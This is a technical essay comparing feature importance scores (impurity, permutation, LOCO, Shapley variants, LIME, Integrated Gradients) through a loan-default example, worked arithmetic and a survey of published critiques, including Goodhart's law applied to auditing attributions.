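# Do Feature Importance Scores Measure What They Are Meant to Measure?

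## Importance scores, what they could measure, and Goodhart's law

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input of a predictive model matters. The inputs are called features, such as the income on a loan application, a pixel in an X-ray, or a word in an email. Many models combine hundreds or thousands of features in ways nobody can follow by eye, and importance scores have become one of the main tools for understanding these models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemistry.

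There is no direct way to measure how much a feature matters. Each importance score is a proxy for some other quantity, and its usefulness depends on which quantity the reader wants to know. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not think of an empirical test that separated problems with the score from problems with the model or side effects of the test itself.

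The running example is a bank's loan model. The bank has records of past loans, each listing some features (income, existing debt, credit score, age, postcode) and an outcome (whether the borrower defaulted). A training algorithm adjusts a function $f$ until its outputs fit those outcomes reasonably well. The bank can then enter a new applicant's features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and get a prediction, such as a 30 percent chance of default. A loss function $L$ measures how far a prediction is from the recorded outcome.

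Some scores are local and some are global. A local score describes a feature's contribution to one prediction, such as how much this applicant's debt contributed to her 30 percent. A global score describes the feature's importance to the model across all applicants. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that the two can disagree without either being wrong. A past bankruptcy may determine the prediction for the one applicant in a hundred who has one, but contribute little on average.

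### The scores and their formulas

Decision trees have a score of their own. A tree sorts past borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, and the training algorithm picks each question so that defaulters and repayers mix less in the resulting groups. Gini impurity measures the mixing. For a group in which a share $q$ defaulted, it equals $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 for an even mix and zero when everyone in the group did the same thing. Impurity importance adds up the improvement from every split on feature $j$:

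$$I_j=\sum_{t\,:\,\text{split on } j}\frac{n_t}{n}\left(i_t-\frac{n_L}{n_t}\,i_L-\frac{n_R}{n_t}\,i_R\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of borrowers in the training data, $n_t$ the number who reach split $t$, $i_t$ their impurity, and $L$ and $R$ mark the two groups after the split. Suppose an income question divides 100 borrowers, half of whom defaulted, into two groups of 50 with default rates of 20 and 80 percent. Impurity drops from 0.5 to 0.32, so income's score increases by 0.18 times the share of all borrowers who reached that split. A random forest averages both the predictions and these scores over many trees. Training already produces the score, so it requires no extra computation, but it exists only for trees.

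Permutation importance works for any model. Leo Breiman proposed it for random forests in 2001, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, set out the general procedure. Take a table of borrowers, shuffle the income column so that each borrower receives somebody else's income, run the unchanged model on the scrambled table, and record how much the loss rises:

$$P_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

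The symbol $x_i^{\pi,j}$ denotes borrower $i$ with feature $j$ shuffled, and $y_i$ is the recorded outcome. The shuffled incomes are still realistic, but they belong to the wrong people. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a ratio instead of a difference, dividing the expected loss with the feature shuffled by the expected loss with it intact. A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the loss does not change. Ratios below 1 also occur, for instance when a model treats a feature as raising risk but the feature goes with lower risk in the data.

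LOCO, short for leave one covariate out, replaces the shuffle with a refit. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it as a measure that needs no assumption that the model is correct. The analyst trains one model on everything and a second model $f_{-j}$ on everything except feature $j$, then compares their errors on fresh cases. With a general loss, the quantity that the procedure estimates is

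$$\psi_j=\mathbb{E}\Big(L\big(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j})\big)-L\big(Y,f(X)\big)\Big)$$

where $X_{-j}$ is the applicant's record without feature $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes LOCO as, up to scaling, a nonparametric version of $R^2$, the familiar share of variation that a regression accounts for. The refit changes what the number means. If the credit score already summarises a borrower's missed payments, a model trained without the missed-payments column can lean on the credit score and lose almost nothing. Shuffling that column in the original model could still do a lot of damage.

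SHAP divides a single prediction among the features. Its mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to split a payoff among players who produced it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to features. Let $v(S)$ stand for the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

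$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big)$$

with $F$ the set of all $p$ features. The fraction is just the weight that results from averaging over every order in which the features could come to light. Take a model with two features. With nothing known, the prediction is the average, 10 percent. Debt alone moves it to 18, income alone to 14, and both together to 30. If debt comes first it adds 8 points, and if it comes second it adds 16, so its Shapley value is 12. Income gets 4 or 12, hence 8. The two values add up to the 20 points between the average and this applicant.

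Lundberg and Lee's main argument for the rule is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that write a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The terms must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score must not fall (consistency).

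The theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, though, so someone still has to decide how to evaluate the model when only income is known. Marginal Shapley values fill in the unknown features from the whole pool of applicants, regardless of income. Conditional Shapley values fill them in from applicants with similar incomes, so a high earner is given the postcodes of other high earners. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based scores, and the source of much of the disagreement between them.

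LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues represent the case as a list of components that are either on or off. For an email, switching a component off means deleting a word; for an image, greying out a patch. The algorithm switches off random subsets, records what the model predicts each time, gives more weight to the variants that stay close to the original, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Formally, LIME picks

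$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $z$ runs over the variants, $z'$ is the on/off version of $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, $G$ is the class of permitted simple models, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the closeness weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee later showed that one particular set of weights, with the penalty removed, makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and that LIME's own choices do not.

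Gradient methods suit neural networks because the software that trains a network already computes gradients. The simplest score is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the prediction changes as feature $j$ moves slightly from its present value. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this score can be zero even when the prediction depends on the feature. Their example is $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, but the whole prediction is due to $x$, since the output at $x=0$ would have been 0. Similarly, a loan model in which risk rises with debt up to a ceiling would give the most indebted applicants a debt score of zero.

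Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5 and the score is 1, which matches the change in output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

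Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both add up in this way and can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with both features at zero in the baseline and $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ in the input. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number and so sets the minimum. Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because the function is fully known and the disagreement is about what counts as a contribution.

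| Score | Scope | Uses recorded outcomes | Refits the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impurity importance | global | yes, those in the training data | no |
| Permutation importance | global | yes | no |
| LOCO | global | yes | yes |
| SHAP | local | no | no |
| LIME | local | no | no |
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients | local | no | no |

SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods compute scores from a model and an input, without using the record of who defaulted. They would therefore return ordinary-looking scores even for a model whose predictions were worthless.

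### Four target quantities

Someone who wants to know whether income matters to the loan model could be after any of four things.

The narrowest thing an importance score could measure is how changing the income affects this model's prediction when the rest of the application stays fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues define a version of this, counterfactual model behaviour, as the values $f$ takes as feature $j$ varies within some radius of its current value. The practical tasks they have in mind are recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and checking for spurious features, such as a hospital watermark that an X-ray model should ignore.

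A feature's contribution to the model's accuracy is a different quantity, and measuring it requires outcomes. A model's predictions can change sharply with a feature without being any more accurate for it, as happens when training picks up a coincidence in the records. Fisher and colleagues are concerned with accuracy, and they use the term "model reliance" instead of "importance" to keep the meaning clear. Among accuracy-based scores, permutation importance concerns the accuracy of the existing model, while LOCO compares that accuracy with what a newly trained model could achieve without the feature.

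The association between income and default in the data involves no model. An analyst can find it by tabulating default rates by income band. The causal effect of income in the world is how a raise would change a borrower's chance of repaying.

A model-level reading of an importance score takes it to describe the trained model, either a feature's effect on the output or its contribution to accuracy. A data-level reading takes the score to describe associations or causes outside the model. These readings can lead to very different conclusions about the same feature. Typing a higher credit score into a loan application form will lower the predicted risk, perhaps by a lot, but it won't change the applicant's ability to repay. Conversely, a column of missed payments may be strongly associated with default and plausibly connected to its causes, yet go unused by a model that gets the same information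 from the credit score.

Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted real newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". As a finding about the model, this was useful and, as far as anyone can tell, correct. The data also contained the association: "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. But the word came from the message headers and had no connection to atheism, so a reader who took its score as a finding about how atheists write would have been wrong, even though the numbers were correct. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that neither the classifier nor its held-out accuracy should be trusted.

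Drawing causal conclusions from importance scores is even harder to justify. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These scores can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which are rarely stated in print and hold even less often.

Fisher and colleagues propose one way to learn about the data rather than about a single model. Many different models may predict default about equally well, and the researchers call this collection a Rashomon set. They compute the lowest and highest reliance on income among the models in the set. If every accurate model must rely on income, that reliance starts to look more like a fact about lending than an accident of one training run. They tried the method on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, without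 being able to inspect its formula. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. As they state, this inference assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS.

### Where a score parts from its target

A score may be defined in a way that doesn't match its target, so that even exact computation on unlimited data gives the wrong quantity. The zero slope for a heavily indebted applicant is one example. Completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's, can cause a similar failure. Suppose predicted risk is high for the young, falls in middle age and then rises again. A 25-year-old applicant is compared with a 65-year-old baseline that has the same predicted risk and differs only in age. Because the two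 predictions are equal, age gets a score of zero, even though being a year older would lower the applicant's predicted risk.

Estimation is a separate source of error. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through conditional expectations, which use the known features to inform guesses about the hidden ones. Their general-purpose methods approximate those expectations by treating the features as independent and, optionally, the model as linear. The number that the software prints therefore differs from the defined value whenever features are correlated. LOCO requires two fitted models, each with its own error. Permutation importance has a subtler problem, which Hooker and Mentch call extrapolation. Shuffling a feature creates combinations of values that no training example resembles. In their example, a model has columns for sex and pregnancy, and the shuffle would test it on pregnant men. In the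 loan data, it might produce a 19-year-old with a forty-year credit history. The model will return a prediction for such a person, but nothing in the data constrained that prediction. Whether this counts as an estimation error depends on the target. The odd predictions are relevant to someone studying how the model behaves on any possible input, but they are noise to someone who wants to learn about real borrowers.

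People can also misread a score that was computed correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, in which researchers computed a Shapley value for each rule and took values close to zero to mean that a rule "had no effect" on the trial's measure of patient survival. The definition doesn't support that interpretation, because a Shapley value averages a rule's effect over many orders in which the rules could be added, and large effects of opposite sign can cancel.

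Finally, someone may optimise the score. Suppose the bank's managers decide that postcode must not matter and tell the data team to retrain the model until postcode's SHAP values are small. The score now influences the model it was supposed to describe. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which adversaries produced arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the predictions, so the model may still use postcode even if its score is small.

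### Goodhart's law

Trouble of this last kind is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". For example, a central bank may notice that some measure of the money supply moves with inflation, begin to steer the money supply, and find that the two no longer move together. The version most people know is from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Goodhart by way of Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability a year earlier.

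*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms by which this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If the proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus random error, then picking the cases with the highest $M$ also picks the cases with the luckiest errors. When both parts follow normal distributions around zero, the expected goal given the proxy is

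$$\mathbb{E}(G\mid M)=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}\,M$$

so with equal variances the true value is on average half of what the proxy shows. An analyst who estimates the permutation importance of 500 features on a small sample and keeps the top ten should expect those ten to contribute less than their scores suggest.

How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. It finds that normally distributed errors do little harm, because a higher proxy still goes with a higher goal, though less reliably. But when extreme errors are common enough, with power-law tails thicker than those of the goal, the correlation turns negative among the top values, and selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

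Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for extreme scores leads to cases where the usual relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. For example, a low importance score for postcode may be a reasonable sign of fairness among ordinary loan models, but a poor one for a model picked from ten thousand for having the lowest score.

In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal. The bank deletes the postcode column, so the importance of postcode must be zero, but the retrained model recovers the applicant's neighbourhood from the branch where she applied.

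The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves a second party with its own goals. For example, a lender who knows that the regulator inspects SHAP values might build a model that discriminates when scoring real applicants but not when scoring the artificial inputs SHAP generates.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional variant does not resemble what Goodhart was describing, and that any definition wide enough to include it would also include much else. The post also argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use. The objection to the regressional variant has some force for importance scores, since people routinely rank features and keep the best without any gaming. Still, this is selection on a noisy proxy, so the shrinkage in the formula occurs whether or not it is called Goodhart's law.

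Misreading a proxy is a different failure from optimising it. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of Goodhart's law requires optimisation to cause the collapse of the relationship between proxy and goal, so it doesn't cover cases where that relationship never existed. An analyst who concludes from a zero score that the model ignores age is wrong before anyone optimises the score, and can avoid the mistake by finding out what the score equals. Optimisation can make a score that was a good guide unreliable once people act on it, even if they read the formula correctly. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports both failures in the automatic scores used to grade explanations from question-answering systems. The scores tracked human ratings poorly and became less informative with repeated use.

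Most of the evidence on importance scores concerns misreading, in the broad sense of assuming that a score measures something it does not. This evidence comes largely from settings where nobody was trying to make the score high or low.

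## What each score equals when it is computed exactly

Suppose the bank records every borrower's income twice, once from the application form and once from a payslip, and the two figures always agree. The columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ hold these figures, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the outcome be $y=x_1$, so income determines it. The data are unlimited and free of noise, so any disagreement between importance scores must come from their definitions.

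### Income recorded twice

Take the model $f=x_1$, which reads the form and ignores the payslip. It predicts perfectly, so its squared error is zero. Shuffling the form column replaces each borrower's income with somebody else's, $x_1^{\pi}$, and the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big(x_1-x_1^{\pi}\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}(x_1)+\mathrm{Var}(x_1^{\pi})=2$$

because the two incomes are independent and have the same mean. The permutation importance of $x_1$ is therefore 2. (Predicting the average for everyone would cost only 1, so a model with the wrong incomes does worse than a model with none.) Shuffling the payslips has no effect on $f$, and $x_2$ scores 0.

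LOCO gives 0 to both columns. If the bank deletes the form column and retrains, the new model uses the same incomes from the payslip column and still predicts perfectly. The retrained model also predicts perfectly if the bank deletes the payslip column instead.

Shapley values concern a single borrower, say one at the point $(1,1)$, whose income is one standard deviation above average. Her prediction is 1, the average prediction is 0, and the two columns share the difference. The marginal and conditional versions agree that $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1\})=1$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. They differ on $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction when only the payslip is known. The marginal version fills in the form from the whole pool of borrowers, whose average is 0. The conditional version fills it in from borrowers with the same payslip, who all have a 1 on the form. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

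$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

Suppose the bank switches to $g=(x_1+x_2)/2$, the average of the two columns. For every borrower who exists, $g$ makes the same prediction as $f$. Shuffling one column now produces an error half as large as before, so the squared error is a quarter as large and each column has a permutation importance of 0.5. The marginal Shapley values become 0.5 each, since either column alone moves the prediction halfway. LOCO and the conditional Shapley values do not change.

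Any model of the form $a x_1+(1-a)x_2$ also predicts perfectly. Its permutation scores are $2a^2$ and $2(1-a)^2$, and its marginal Shapley values at $(1,1)$ are $a$ and $1-a$. These scores have no upper bound, as the last column of the table illustrates.

| Score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $f=x_1$ | $g=(x_1+x_2)/2$ | $h=2x_1-x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 8 and 2 |
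| LOCO | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Marginal Shapley at (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Conditional Shapley at (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The three models differ only for borrowers whose form and payslip disagree, and there are no such borrowers. Permutation importance and marginal Shapley values still evaluate the model on mismatched forms and payslips. On a model-level reading, the resulting scores are right. A clerk's typing error changes the prediction of $f$ if it is on the form but not if it is on the payslip, and under $h$ an error on the form has double the effect. On a data-level reading, the same scores are badly misleading, because the two columns have exactly the same relation to default.

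LOCO can mislead in the opposite way. Each column scores zero because it can be dropped on its own. But an analyst who deleted both columns because of those scores could only predict the average, with a loss of 1.

Some researchers repair permutation importance by drawing the replacement value from borrowers who resemble the original on every other feature. With a duplicated column, this conditional shuffle hands each borrower back her own income, and both scores drop to 0, as with LOCO. *Disentangled Feature Importance* proves that the match is general. If the model is the true regression function and the loss is squared error, then LOCO and half the conditional permutation score both equal

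$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\;\big|\;X_{-j}\big)\Big]$$

which is the variation left in the best possible prediction once all the other features are known. So a conditional shuffle cures the problem of impossible borrowers by changing the target quantity to LOCO's.

### Permutation importance in a linear model

The permutation scores in the table are all twice the square of a coefficient, which is no accident of the example. For a linear model $\hat\beta_0+\sum_j\hat\beta_j x_j$ fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch show that the average permutation importance over all shuffles of the training data is

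$$P_j=2\,\hat\beta_j^{\,2}\;\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

They credit the result to earlier papers, including the one by Fisher and colleagues.

To prove this, let $e_i$ be the model's error for borrower $i$. After the shuffle the error is $e_i+\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})$, and squaring it gives the old squared error, a cross term, and $\hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-x_{ij}^{\pi})^2$. The cross term averages to zero because least squares leaves errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature in the model. The last term averages to $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the feature's variance, because the average squared gap between a borrower's value and a randomly chosen one is twice the variance.

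The formula does not include correlations between features. Correlations do affect the coefficients the regression finds, and with an exact copy the regression has no unique solution, since $f$, $g$ and $h$ all fit perfectly. But given the coefficients, a feature's score is the same whether it is independent of the others or nearly identical to one of them. The variance matters more than people may expect. A model that gives income a high permutation importance elsewhere would give it a low one at a branch whose customers all earn about the same.

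LOCO behaves quite differently in the same setting. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, a comparison of LOCO with Shapley values, give its value for a linear model as

$$\psi_j=\beta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\Big(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid X_{-j}]\Big)^2$$

so the squared coefficient is multiplied by only that part of the feature's variation which the other features can't predict. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the second factor is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. LOCO is then $0.19\beta_j^2$ while permutation importance is still $2\beta_j^2$.

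The permutation formula applies only to linear models. More flexible models, such as random forests, have to extrapolate to the shuffled records, and their scores change with the correlation between features.

### Which Shapley value?

For $f$, only one of the marginal and conditional Shapley values gives the payslip column any importance, yet both satisfy Shapley's axioms. Later authors usually list four. Under efficiency, the shares add up to the total. Under symmetry, two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares. Under the dummy axiom, a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Under linearity, also called additivity, when two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

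All of these are conditions on the game $v$, not on the model. Under conditional filling-in, learning the payslip figure moves the expected prediction from 0 to 1, so the payslip is an active player in the game even though $f$ doesn't use it. By symmetry, it then receives half the credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" as a reason for choosing one attribution method, because researchers had already found many ways to turn a model into a game, each with its own unique Shapley values. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure gave seven of the ten features a coefficient of zero, but those seven still had non-zero conditional Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness review, such a score could persuade an auditor that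 a model uses a feature it was built to exclude.

They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's theorem for SHAP. The theorem leaves out symmetry as redundant, but a rule can satisfy its three properties without being the Shapley value. One such rule always reveals the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with the change in expected output when it is revealed. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature equal to 1, this rule gives nearly all the credit to the third feature when ones are rare in the data.

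Conditional values computed exactly on the training data can also give every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Suppose an applicant's income, debt and every other figure are each unique in the data. Then the only record that matches her on any one feature is her own, so whichever feature comes first in the order accounts for the whole prediction. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all get the same share. The usual remedy is to average over similar records instead of identical ones, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the amount of smoothing changes the scores and saw no clear way to choose it.

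Their own method, Baseline Shapley, replaces unknown features with the values of one reference input. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms, this time stated for the model itself. They consider it useful that the analyst chooses the reference input. For example, if it has the same age as a rejected loan applicant, none of the rejection is attributed to age, which is sensible if the explanation should cover only things she could change.

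A causal argument for the marginal version comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They separate the applicant's actual income from the number that somebody enters into the model. Out in the world, income, debt and postcode influence one another in ways nobody fully knows. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output, and changing one input leaves the rest alone. In Judea Pearl's notation, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, the expected output after fixing the inputs in a set $T$ is

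$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\big]$$

with the remaining inputs $X_{\bar T}$ drawn from their ordinary joint distribution. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Marginal Shapley values therefore describe what the inputs do to the output, and they require no theory of how income affects debt.

Janzing and colleagues therefore hold that SHAP should use the marginal values that Lundberg and Lee's approximation yields, and that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define it with conditional ones. They wrote partly to stop others from changing the software to estimate the conditional values more accurately.

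I find their argument stronger than their experiments, which compared both versions with the known contributions in linear models. The comparison was almost certain to favor the marginal version, because they defined a feature's known contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

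*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is acceptable and calls the choice between them a catch-22.

Their main complaint about conditional values is that the scores depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. The applicant from the earlier example shows how. Her expected risk of default was 10 percent with nothing known, 18 with her debt known, 14 with her income known and 30 with both, so debt scored 12 points and income 8. Now list her income twice and recompute the conditional values for three features. Debt comes first in only a third of the orders, and in the rest at least one income column precedes it:

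$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac13(18-10)+\tfrac23(30-14)\approx 13.3$$

Each income column gets about 3.3, or 6.7 for the pair. The prediction and the information behind it haven't changed, but the duplicate column has raised debt's score relative to income's. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same function could report different scores for a sensitive feature if only one of them includes a perfectly correlated stand-in.

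Marginal values have a problem because they depend on the model's outputs for borrowers who don't exist. Suppose an engineer adds a feature $x_3=x_1x_2$. Computing the marginal values then requires evaluating the model at points where $x_3$ isn't the product of the other two, which is again extrapolation. The gap between $f$ and $h$ in the table also comes from this kind of extrapolation.

Other objections apply even when the features are independent and both versions agree. Linearity has little intuitive appeal, since it is hard to say what the sum of two games represents, but Shapley's uniqueness result fails without it. Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. Each feature then scores $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each scores 0.5. Equal credit is defensible for a product,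 since neither factor contributes without the other. But the scores don't reflect how differently the prediction responds to each feature, since raising the small one by 1 would add 10 and raising the large one by 1 would add 0.1.

The sign of a score can also mislead. Consider a model that predicts $2-(x-1)^2$ from a single feature $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, so a person at $x=1$, whose prediction is 2, gets a Shapley value of 2. This score is positive because her prediction is above the average. Her prediction is already at its maximum, so a higher $x$ would lower it, although she might reasonably infer the opposite from the positive score.

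*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that there are functions and inputs for which the exact Shapley value of a relevant feature is zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. The proof does not establish how often this happens in models that people train in practice.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply to Kumar and colleagues that the marginal and conditional versions, which they call "interventional" and "observational", suit different purposes. They recommend marginal values for learning how a particular model behaves, and conditional values for using a model to learn about the process that produced the data.

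For their example of explaining the model, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional values, then set the top-ranked features to their averages, one after another, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They acknowledge that this follows from the mathematics, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is the change in the model's score from setting that feature to its mean. The test does confirm that conditional values can lead an applicant to change features the model ignores.

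The experiment used gene activity measurements from patients with leukaemia. The simulated drug response was the sum of 40 genes picked at random from 1,000, plus noise, so the genes that mattered were known. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 at every point in the list, because a gene that the Lasso had dropped could still get credit through the genes correlated with it.

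This second result is more informative because the definitions didn't guarantee it. Spreading credit over correlated genes is a good way to draw up a shortlist for the laboratory, but it can't identify which gene is responsible. Similarly, when income is recorded twice, the conditional version splits the credit evenly no matter which column, if either, affects default.

Chen and colleagues also found that an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, did about as well with marginal values as the Lasso did with conditional ones. Fitting and tuning the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

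They also see a use for conditional values in audits. One model was trained to predict five-year mortality from health survey data on 25,535 people, with body mass index left out. Body mass index got a marginal score of zero but a clearly non-zero conditional score. Such a conditional score, which Sundararajan and Najmi count as a defect, could help reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature it officially excludes. The researchers concede that an auditor could also just check the correlations.

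Other options use causal knowledge about the features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes counting only some of the possible orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If a clerk fills in the form from the payslip, the payslip comes first and gets all the credit for the prediction of $f$, even though $f$ uses only the form. If the payslip is instead copied from the form, the form gets all the credit. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

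*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead bases the value function on interventions in the world, so that changing one feature also changes whatever it influences. The resulting values equal the marginal ones when two features are correlated only through a common cause, and the conditional ones when the features influence each other in a cycle. An analyst who takes this approach has to know or assume which of these structures holds.

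### The statisticians' case for LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that Shapley's axioms belong in statistics. They study global importance in the population, using a Shapley value whose payoff for a set of features $S$ is the accuracy that a model can reach when trained only on those features. This Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores, one for each subset of the other features. The axioms were designed for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, where it makes sense to ask what every smaller group would have earned. But most subsets of features make poor models that nobody would use, so it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in them. It is also not obvious that importance should add up, particularly when features interact.

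They also object on practical grounds that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no meaning comparable to that of a LOCO score, which is a rise in prediction error. They add that estimating these Shapley values accurately can require thousands of refits.

Some earlier researchers recommended Shapley values for correlated features because two duplicate features both get zero under LOCO but equal positive Shapley values. Verdinelli and Wasserman are unconvinced, because with enough duplicates, all of them look unimportant under Shapley values too. If the outcome is $\beta X_1$ plus noise, and $X_1$ has variance 1 and is one of $d$ identical columns, each column's Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$.

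The error can also go the other way. Suppose $X_1$ has a coefficient of zero but is identical to $d-1$ other columns with coefficient $\gamma$ each. LOCO is zero, and the Shapley value is an equal share of the explained variance, $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, which can be large. (Their preprint prints $\gamma^2d^2$, more than the entire variance available, but the point survives the correction.)

They suggest three axioms to replace Shapley's. Importance should be zero exactly when the regression function doesn't depend on the feature, it should not depend on correlations between that feature and the others, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. They admit that the third is debatable. Decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three. It equals the LOCO value the feature would have if it kept its own distribution but were independent of the other features, divided by the feature's variance.

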